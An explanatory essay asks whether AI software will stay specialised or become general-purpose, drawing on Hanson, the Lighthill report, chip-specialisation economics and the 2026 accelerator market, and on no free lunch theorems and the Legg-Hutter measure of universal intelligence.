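# Will AI Software Stay Specialised or Become General-Purpose?

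## The claim that AI software will stay specialised

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. A specialised system, or narrow AI, is built or trained for only one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general model is a single trained model usable for many unrelated tasks; the best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. For decades some researchers and economists have expected specialised systems to prevail, with computers growing more powerful but software remaining narrow compared with a human mind, at least for a very long time.

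### Hanson's argument

A chess match prompted one of the clearest statements of this expectation. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in New York. According to IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard time controls, and it did so by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Much of that speed was useful only for chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credited 480 custom chess chips with most of the machine's computing power. IBM also hired grandmasters to advise the team and improved its databases of endgames.

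Within days of the match, Robin Hanson (1997) discussed it in *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, a message to an internet mailing list. Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology and later a professor of economics, noted that AI had again passed a long-awaited milestone with a fairly narrow system and ordinary software engineering. He had no doubt that software as broad as a human mind would one day be possible, but he asked how long the drawbacks of breadth, weighed against its benefits, would delay it.

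He thought general-purpose software would bring only modest benefits, because the world already has plenty of people with general minds and leaves much of their ability unused. People can learn a remarkable variety of things, yet many complain of spending all day on one narrow task. Some leave promising careers out of boredom, and others fight for promotion to get a wider view. He also expected general-purpose software, like any large program, to run more slowly and take longer to write, test and maintain. It would also need common sense, the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people draw on, and somebody would have to write all of it down.

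Hanson inferred a division of labour in which people keep the most general reasoning and computers take the routine, specific tasks. If so, "the generality boundary between computer and human reasoning may move slowly". Computers get faster, but people also get better at general tasks, partly by learning to program and use computers. He expected that techniques for speeding up and modifying human brains would eventually arrive, and if they came soon enough, AI might never displace people at general work.

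The argument about benefits is incomplete. Hanson showed that one job uses little of a worker's breadth, but a program can do many different jobs for many employers, so its breadth may be valuable even if each job is narrow.

The next day, the writer Damien Broderick objected to the part about costs. Broderick (1997), in *Re: Is Software Generality Overrated?*, pointed out that every human takes between 7 and 35 years to absorb the tacit knowledge that a functioning mind needs, whereas engineers would have to compile it for computers only once and could then copy it. He conceded that the compiling was going badly. Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand, had reportedly taken a century of human labour without getting very far. Hanson (1997), in a reply also titled *Re: Is Software Generality Overrated?*, answered that people would have the same advantage once "uploads", or human minds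 copied onto computers, existed, so the question was which would come first. Broderick's point therefore holds as long as there are no uploads. However, copying only spreads the cost of writing and testing general software over every user, without reducing the cost of running it, which recurs with each use.

### The Lighthill report

Hanson closed by asking for sources on a "lightfoot" panel in Britain that, as he recalled, had come to a similar conclusion in the early 1970s. He almost certainly meant the survey that the mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, since the name is similar and the country, date and conclusion match. The survey was not the work of a panel. Lighthill described it as one outsider's personal view after two months of reading and correspondence, and the historian Agar (2020), in *What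 is science for?*, found that he had charged for thirty-nine days' work. The council did have a separate panel on long-range computing research in 1972, and in June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three AI researchers and psychologists. Hanson may have written "panel" because he remembered one of these.

The survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains responses from four other scientists. Lighthill found that programs across the field generally did well when their developers had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one problem, and badly when the developers aimed at generality. His favourite success was DENDRAL, a program that infers a molecule's structure from mass-spectrometer readings and owed its results to a painstaking study of the chemistry. He called general problem-solving programs "wholly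 discouraging".

Lighthill blamed what mathematicians call the combinatorial explosion. A general method that uses no knowledge of its subject has to try possibilities, and the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If each chess position allows thirty moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. A computer a thousand times faster therefore looks only about two moves further ahead. To rule out possibilities without trying them, a program needs knowledge of the particular subject. Lighthill therefore saw no reason to expect that more computing power would make AI broader, and he forecast that practical AI would become increasingly specialised over the following twenty-five years.

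Lighthill's twenty-five-year forecast ran to 1997 and was mostly right. The Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt (2022) recounts in *From So Simple a Beginning* that the commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules within one field. Deep Blue also fitted the forecast, since it relied on knowledge taken from grandmasters and on enormous speed. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his forecast is not evidence for or against later systems.

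His survey is weaker as evidence that generality is unattainable. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council had steered him before he began. A man with that conviction would have favoured specialised work anyway. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had missed the underlying difficulty, which was that nobody yet knew how to represent knowledge of the world inside a computer. McCarthy admitted that inventors of general schemes had repeatedly promised too much, but he thought more schemes would come and that one would most likely prove adequate eventually. He also expected master-level chess to require the ability to recognise "chess ideas" and not just better searching of moves, whereas IBM attributes Deep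 Blue's strength to brute force. A narrow method had succeeded at a task that seemed to need something like general understanding, and this has happened often enough to make the specialist forecast attractive.

Humphrys (1997) made the same forecast as Hanson, but for a different reason. In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, a talk he gave in Cambridge that August, he expected chess programs and expert systems to keep improving in their restricted domains but still lack common sense. He argued that a human-like mind needs a society of its own kind to grow up in, and that there is no room on the planet to give millions of robots one. He did expect learning machines to move out of the laboratory within thirty years.

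### Programs that learn

Hanson's costs, and most of Lighthill's examples, concern programs whose knowledge people enter by hand. Present-day AI mostly acquires its knowledge differently, and readers need a few terms to follow the later debate.

A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. In the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1958, a unit sends its signal only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Changing the weights can change how a unit behaves even if its connections stay the same. For example, if a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the first input can set it off alone. If the first weight is lowered to 0.4, the unit responds only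 when both inputs are 1, because each weight is below the threshold but their sum, 0.7, is above it.

A network stores its knowledge in its weights. A large modern network has many billions of them, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm called backpropagation compares it with the desired output. Working backwards layer by layer, the algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, then shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of these steps, the network may recognise faces or tumours without anyone having written rules for doing so. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, makes rewarded actions more likely instead of comparing outputs with correct answers.

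A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers begin with pretraining, the broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. They then usually adapt the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and by reinforcement learning. According to Shadbolt, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and 45 terabytes of training data.

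Language models change Hanson's calculation because they acquire whatever common sense they have by learning to predict text, so no one has to write it down. Breadth instead requires data, computing time and electricity.

### Later versions of the claim

The technology writer Kevin Kelly still expected AI to stay specialised in April 2017, when neural networks were already winning at Go. In his essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, he argued against the idea of a superhuman AI. He described intelligence as a bundle of many abilities. A squirrel remembers the location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but is a poor thinker in most other ways. He denied that even human minds are general-purpose, because evolution produced their peculiar bundle of abilities for survival on this planet. He expected AIs to follow the ordinary engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything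 at once, so a machine for all purposes does each job less well than a machine built for that job. He predicted hundreds of new "species of thinking", none of them general, though he added that he could be wrong.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, responded to this claim in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left open whether machine intelligence would remain a bundle of separate abilities, but argued that even if it did, one mind could still be superior to another. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them. Machines might likewise overtake people one ability at a time, with no single moment at which it happens.

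Kelly's engineering rule is compatible with this, because it compares a general machine with specialised machines, while Felten compares it with people. Elsewhere in the essay, Kelly asks whether human intelligence might already be at or near the limit. He gives no evidence that it is, and his own examples of calculators and search engines show machines well ahead of people at arithmetic and memory. Wherever people fall short of the limit, a general system could do worse than a specialised one and still do better than a person. Whether it would then be worth using depends on price and convenience. Hanson started from these considerations, and Eric Drexler's later picture of AI as a collection of separate services also concerns them.

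By 2022 the claim was becoming harder to defend. Shadbolt still described AI systems as "singular task-achieving architectures" and thought general AI unlikely any time soon. His main evidence was the difficulty of transfer, in which learning one task improves performance on another. He wrote that applying the insight and effort behind Deep Blue to a different task had proved much harder. According to IBM, financial modellers did make wide use of the machine's architecture, but they reused only its way of evaluating many possibilities quickly. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the attempt to turn it into a physician produced assistants for routine tasks. Shadbolt also reported, however, that developers could adapt GPT-3 to a wide range of tasks, and he placed it among the "foundation models" on which others would build, so "singular" no longer described the most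 advanced language model in his own survey. His other reasons for doubt included AI's lack of a body, purposes and self-awareness, but a system can lack all of these and still be useful for many unrelated jobs.

### Three claims in one

What sounds like one forecast contains three statements that can be true or false separately.

The growth of computing power is the least controversial point. By IBM's figures, a chess program could evaluate 1,100 positions a second in 1962, and Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million in 1997. Shadbolt estimates that the processors used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 were a million times more powerful than Deep Blue. They too were used to play a single board game, so software did stay specialised as computing power grew over those two decades, at least in the famous cases.

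People have meant different things by the claim that AI software will stay specialised. Lighthill thought nobody would be able to build general programs before the end of the twentieth century. Hanson thought they were possible but would not be profitable for a long time, and Kelly thought specialised systems would always outperform them. One working general model is enough to show that such systems can be built. Testing Hanson's view requires knowing what the model costs and whether people buy it, and testing Kelly's requires comparing it with specialised systems on the same task.

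Hanson assumed in passing that human thinking is the measure of breadth when he spoke of software as broad and general as humans. Kelly rejected that assumption. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, also reject it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), where they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. If they are right, anyone who calls software "specialised compared with human thinking" is comparing one limited range of abilities with another, and the result depends on which tasks are included.

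### Two axes of generality

Some of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general AI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is about doing the important tasks that humans can do. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so his definition is about learning.

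Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer learning, because one can measure how fast a system picks up a new task, whereas a list of everything it should be able to do never ends. They propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any human task and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach, though they don't define "useful". This is a surprisingly broad aim for a paper that argues against generality, because although the finished skills would be specialised, the learner behind them would have to be able to acquire almost any skill that matters.

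Chess programs show that a system can be more general in what it can learn than in what it can do. Deep Blue was narrow in both respects, since it could play only chess and could not have taught itself anything else. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2018, used a single learning algorithm to master chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go through self-play, with a separately trained network for each game. Its trained chess network is as narrow as Deep Blue in what it can do. The algorithm is general among board games but narrow compared with everything a person can learn, because it needs clear rules and a definite winner.

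A language model can typically draft a contract, explain a proof and correct a program on the day of its release. But its weights don't change as it works, so it keeps nothing from that work unless the software around it stores notes or its developers train it further. A newly hired clerk can do much less on the first morning but will know most of the office's business within a year.

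## Whether computing hardware is becoming more general or more specialised

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Shadbolt traces the idea to a paper that the mathematician Alan Turing wrote years before he proposed his test of machine intelligence. Turing imagined simple machines, each following a fixed table of rules, and proved that one such machine could imitate all the others. It only needs to read a description of another machine's rules along with that machine's input. People now call such a description a program.

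Early electronic computers were awkward to switch between tasks. ENIAC, an American machine of 1946, could in theory perform any computation, but it mostly computed artillery tables, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*). John von Neumann's design of 1945 removed the need for rewiring by storing instructions in memory along with data, so that changing the computer's task meant loading different instructions.

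In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead built a universal processor, the 4004, and programmed it to behave like a calculator. Busicom's customers still got a machine that only did arithmetic. Turing's result is about what hardware can run, and it doesn't provide a method for writing a broad program. Most software has been narrow, even though nearly all computers have been universal for decades.

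### How universal processors won

Universal processors succeeded even though a circuit built for one job is faster and uses less power than a universal processor running a program for the same job. Thompson and Spanuth explain this with a cycle that the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described in technologies useful to many industries. Early buyers pay for improvements, the better product attracts more buyers, and their money pays for further improvements. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in a decade, and by one estimate processors improved about 400,000-fold after 1971. Anyone who paid for a custom chip was likely to see universal processors catch up within a few years.

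Electric motors, unlike processors, became more specialised. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, over a quarter of an average household's monthly income, so the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 "home motor" that owners could attach to various appliances. Motors then improved more slowly than processors, and manufacturers now put a 4-watt motor in a hand-held fan and a 1,400-watt motor in a blender. If motors had improved as fast as processors, one cheap model might eventually have been powerful enough for every kitchen appliance.

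Thompson and Spanuth argue that processors have started to become more specialised, as motors did. Until about 2004, smaller transistors allowed chips to run faster. According to US government figures, performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013. A dollar buys about fifty times as much computing after a decade of 48% annual improvement, but only about twice as much at 8%. Slower improvement gives customers less reason to replace their machines, which leaves less money for improving the next generation, just as a leading-edge factory has come to cost about $7 billion. Funding for general-purpose chips shrinks further when customers move to specialised ones.

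### When a specialised chip pays

In their model, a buyer can pay for one specialised chip and keep it, or spend the same amount over the years on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip starts out faster but never improves. It is the better choice if it does more work in total over the period.

Let *s* be the specialised chip's speed divided by the general-purpose chip's speed at the start, λ the yearly improvement of general-purpose chips, and *T* the number of years over which the two choices cost the same. The buyer breaks even when

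s = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, as a multiple of their starting speed. *T* depends on prices:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κ × N))

Here *m* is the number of years a buyer keeps each general-purpose chip, *F* the fixed cost of developing the specialised chip, *N* the number of specialised chips made, and κ the cost of producing one more chip of either kind. Thompson and Spanuth set *m* at 4 years, *F* at $30 million and κ at $50. They also assume that fixed costs add another $50 to the cost of each general-purpose chip.

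Suppose a company makes a million specialised chips. Each costs $80, including $30 of fixed costs, against $100 for a general-purpose chip. Since $100 pays for four years of general-purpose computing, $80 pays for 3.2 years. General-purpose chips that improve by 48% a year average twice their starting speed over that time, so the specialised chip has to be at least twice as fast as they are at the start. If the company makes only 83,000 chips, each costs about $411, enough for 16.5 years of general-purpose computing. The specialised chip then has to be about 100 times as fast.

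The table gives the break-even volumes that Thompson and Spanuth calculated, together with the years of use that their formula for *T* implies.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement | Years of use | Chips needed at 8% yearly improvement | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |

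The figures for the smallest volumes are not believable, because nobody keeps a chip for 46 years, let alone 82. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. For a run of a million chips, used for a plausible 3.2 years, the same slowdown reduces the required speed-up from 2 times to about 1.13 times. The calculation also omits the cost of rewriting software, which favours staying with general-purpose chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million, at $11 a line.

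### What specialised chips give up

An ordinary processor, or CPU, must handle almost any calculation, so its designers use much of the chip's area to store data close at hand and relatively little to do many calculations at once. Specialised circuits do better when the calculations are numerous and independent, come in a predictable order, need little data from memory and tolerate rounding. Neural networks suit them well because most of the work is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results.

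Graphics processors, or GPUs, were originally for drawing images on screens. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel CPU that does 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia GPU that does 3,584 at about a third of the clock speed, or roughly forty times as many calculations a second. But the GPU takes at least six times as many clock cycles to get data from its nearest memory, so it handles unpredictable work badly, and most software cannot run on it at all. Nvidia, which sells GPUs, reported a speed-up of more than 35 times for AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and led to such networks being rapidly adopted.

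Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is more specialised, because it handles only neural networks. In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It developed its own chip, which experts estimate cost tens of millions of dollars, and reported a gain equivalent to seven years of Moore's law, or a factor of about eleven at one doubling every two years.

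Some chips are limited to a single network design. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip for transformers, the design behind most language models. It promised about ten times the speed of Nvidia's next GPUs. Such a chip needs no circuitry for other designs, but it becomes useless if developers abandon the transformer. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) warn that calculations that change rapidly may never get specialised chips, because the demand can disappear too soon. Sohu also competes with GPUs rather than CPUs, and GPUs are still improving quickly. NVIDIA (2025) reported that its Blackwell generation did ten times as much work per megawatt as the one before. In the model, this means λ is high again, and a buyer has more reason to wait.

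### The market in 2026

Companies now spend far more on AI accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that speed up neural networks, than they did when Thompson and Spanuth wrote. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. A year later it was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the accelerators sold by early 2026 had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia model. They needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google owned the most AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a lead that Epoch AI attributes to TPUs.

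Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025, "We've entered the virtuous cycle of AI." The phrase fits because the cycle that once funded better general-purpose processors now funds better accelerators.

Sales of ordinary processors have recovered too. Intel's data-centre and AI division took in $6.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 59% more than a year earlier, according to 莊's *CPU重返AI戰場誰將勝出？*, a Chinese-language article on the return of the CPU. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the closest fiscal quarter was still about fourteen times as large. Intel and AMD shipped 8.13 million data-centre processors in the third quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* puts the yearly growth at more than 20%, the highest in nearly five years. Quartz reported a shortage earlier in the year, when Intel warned Chinese customers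 that they could wait up to six months for some server processors.

Much of this demand comes from AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. The model runs on accelerators, but the programs it operates mostly run on CPUs. 莊 describes a study by Georgia Tech and Intel in which CPU work took more than half of the total time in each of the five agent tasks tested. Training can also need CPUs. Analysts at Futurum Group point to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises in simulations that run on CPUs. The research firm TrendForce expects data centres to have one CPU for every one or two GPUs, up from one for every four to eight.

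Intel and AMD both sell CPUs and so have an interest in such findings. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* raised the expected annual growth of the server CPU market from 18% to over 35%, which would bring the market to more than $120 billion by 2030. By July 2026 the company was forecasting $220 billion. The shipments and the shortage are better evidence than these forecasts, and they already show a substantial recovery.

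Thompson and Spanuth were right that AI would move to specialised chips on a huge scale. They knew that a specialised chip often needs a CPU to control it, but in their model the two compete for the same buyer's money. For AI agents they are complements, so spending on accelerators also helps fund better CPUs. Owners of personal computers may still be worse off. Shipments of PC processors fell in the third quarter of 2026 as components, especially memory, became more expensive. Nvidia has been signing multi-year contracts for memory, so AI is probably part of the reason.

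### Hawkins's analogy

Jeff Hawkins, who made handheld computers before turning to neuroscience, is more optimistic. He predicts in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that AI will move from dedicated systems to universal ones, as computers did. He accepts that a custom chip can still beat a general-purpose computer at any particular task, but says that engineers usually prefer the general-purpose machine because it is cheaper and more convenient. As more people use the same design, more effort goes into improving it. His other reason is that some of the most valuable future jobs will involve problems nobody has anticipated. Robots building a habitat on Mars, for example, would have to improvise, unlike a robot that paints cars, which should do exactly the same thing every day.

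The economic half of the analogy fits well. Users of a general model share the cost of improving it, while a firm that builds its own narrow model takes much the same risk as the buyer of a custom chip, since a better general model may soon overtake it. The costs of training and running each model also matter. But the history of chips shows that the advantage of general models depends on rapid improvement. When CPU improvement slowed, large buyers went back to specialised chips, and general models could lose customers in the same way if their progress slowed.

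The technical half is weaker. Turing proved that a universal computer can do everything a special-purpose computer can do, though it may take longer. No such proof covers general models, so a general model may fail at a task that a specialised system performs well.

Hawkins also used "universal" to mean a machine that can not only do many tasks but also keep learning new things without erasing what it knows. He thought this would require copying principles of the brain, because existing neural networks would get stuck. Language models have become broad without following his plan, but their fixed weights rule out continuous learning, his first requirement. The commercial shift towards general systems that he expected is therefore under way, but with machines that don't meet his definition of universal.

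### Narrower chips, broader software

Busicom's calculator used a universal chip to run one narrow program, whereas today's language models are general but run on chips that are useless for most software. Deep Blue's custom chips were specialised for a task, chess, but a TPU is specialised for a kind of arithmetic. It does the same multiplications whether the network is translating a letter or analysing a molecule. The weights and the input differ between those jobs, but they are data that the chip loads from memory.

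General models also make specialised chips easier to pay for. If every task needed its own kind of calculation, few tasks would justify a $30 million chip. A model that serves many tasks combines their demand, which raises *N* in Thompson and Spanuth's formula and lowers the speed-up a chip needs to break even.

Specialised hardware alone did not make software general. The early products that Thompson and Spanuth list, such as Skype's translator and the voice systems in Siri and Alexa, used the same kind of network for narrow jobs. A general model that books a flight or tests a program still has to operate a browser or a compiler, which runs on an ordinary CPU.

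## What learning theory says about general-purpose learners

Turing's proof has no counterpart for learning methods. The best-known theorem about them seems to count against general-purpose learners, and people often cite it as proof that developers have to design every learning system for a particular kind of problem.

### The no free lunch theorem

A learning algorithm is a fixed rule that uses examples with known answers to guess the answers to new cases. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that any two such algorithms each outperform the other on, loosely speaking, the same number of possible tasks. He counted only cases outside the training examples, because an algorithm can get the examples right by memorising them. If there are *c* possible answers, every algorithm has the same average error rate over all possible tasks, (*c* − 1)/*c*,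 which is one half for yes-or-no questions.

A year later Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best of many candidates, such as the cheapest delivery route. A problem *f* gives each candidate a score. The algorithm tries candidates one at a time and uses the scores so far to choose the next. For any two algorithms A and B,

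Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

Here *m* is the number of different candidates tried, Φ is any measure of how good their scores are, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over every possible problem. A method that always moves towards better scores therefore does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse scores. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do worse than it on others.

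### Three inputs and eight tasks

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a task assigns yes or no to each of three inputs, so there are eight possible tasks. The learner sees the first two answers and has to guess the third. Learner A repeats the first two answers if they agree and otherwise guesses yes. Learner B always guesses the opposite of A.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | A's guess | B's guess |
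|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Both learners get the third answer right on four of the eight tasks. A cleverer rule would do no better, because whichever two answers the learner sees, exactly two tasks fit them, and those two tasks have opposite answers for the third input.

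The result depends on counting all eight tasks equally. If the all-yes and all-no tasks each came up a quarter of the time, and the other six each came up one time in twelve, learner A would be right two thirds of the time and learner B one third.

### What equal counting assumes

Counting all tasks equally assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so all algorithms do equally badly there. The theorem doesn't favour specialised systems either, because a program designed only for proteins would also be right half the time on average across all possible yes-or-no tasks.

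Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes counting all possible tasks equally as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the real world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the tasks it meets. To defend an algorithm, one therefore has to show not only that real tasks are unevenly distributed, but that they are uneven in a way that suits it. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher sets aside some of the data, tests several algorithms on it and keeps the best one. Always keeping the worst one would win on just as many possible tasks.

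Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that Wolpert has to justify equal counting just as anyone else would have to justify a different weighting, and that he has not done so. They defend a weaker claim that needs no weighting. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the table, A fails when the answers are yes, yes and no, and B succeeds. The weaker claim rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any learner could. One learner might still do well on every task that people care about, if those tasks have enough in common.

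### Do real tasks have something in common?

One candidate for a common feature is simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible data are patternless, like the coin tosses. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Giving all tasks equal weight therefore gives almost all the weight to tasks with patternless data.

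In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns, so one kind of network can learn many unrelated tasks. They tested the data by using networks to compress the answers in each data set. If a network predicts the answers better than chance, one can store the network and a short list of corrections instead of the answers. With enough examples this takes less space, but no network of limited size would save space on random answers. They saved a lot of space on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard collections of photographs, so the answers in these data sets were almost certainly not random.

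Goldblum and colleagues tested neural networks designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong together, on tables about airline delays, clicks on advertisements and other subjects. They turned the tables into pictures with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no such relation. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical guarantee based only on how far each trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. The researchers trained a separate network for each table, so the experiment is evidence that one design can learn many tasks. It doesn't show that a single trained model can do them all, or that an image network is as good with tables as a method made for tables.

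They also tested language models on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which follows the rule (2 + *i*) × *i*. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer rules, and this effect was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would. The bias towards simplicity therefore comes partly from the network's design.

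Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, provide stronger evidence that this preference for simplicity matters, because they varied it. Each task was a rule that assigned a yes or no to each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. A network learned 64 of the answers and had to predict the other 64. It did well if the rule was simple and badly if it was very complex. When they weakened the preference by starting from larger random weights, the network did considerably worse on the simple rules. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted the examples did no better than chance.

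A learner that prefers simple rules can still generalise badly if its training examples are too narrow. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the right answer is the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every answer is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. Eight strings chosen at random would almost certainly have revealed the right rule. General learning therefore requires broad data as well as a suitable learner, which is one reason to expect pretraining on varied text to matter.

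Some simple rules are also hard for present networks to learn. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out some short programs that need many repeated steps. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps, but it can still work with only a finite length of text. This last limit applies to general and specialised models alike, because every real computer has limited memory.

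Wolpert had already answered earlier arguments from simplicity. He argued that their proponents assume short programs are more likely and then find, unsurprisingly, that algorithms biased towards short programs do better, which is consistent with his theorem. His logic is right, but Goldblum and colleagues measured real data sets and found them compressible, so there is evidence for the assumption for those data. No theorem can guarantee that future tasks will resemble past ones. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, and it affects a specialised learner as much as a general one.

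### A formula for universal intelligence

If simple tasks count for more than complex ones, it becomes possible to give a learner a score for generality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed such a score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

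Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, the person or program whose intelligence is being measured. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

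Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, and intelligence tests count that as correct, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Deep Blue would score very low. Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue would earn almost no reward in any other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

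The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every step it considers all the environments that fit its experience and weights them by simplicity. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there is no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces some result, one has to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run forever, and Turing proved that no method can always identify which. Even if the complexities were known, there would be far too many possible futures to work through.

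The measure itself has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that one can only approach its value by calculating for longer and longer, which makes a practical test hard to build.

Hutter's agent extends Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that also favours short programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents that method as proof that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, whatever the structure is. But no computer can run the method, so it is weak evidence about software. Lattimore and Hutter did prove that some algorithm beats chance on average if simple tasks are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

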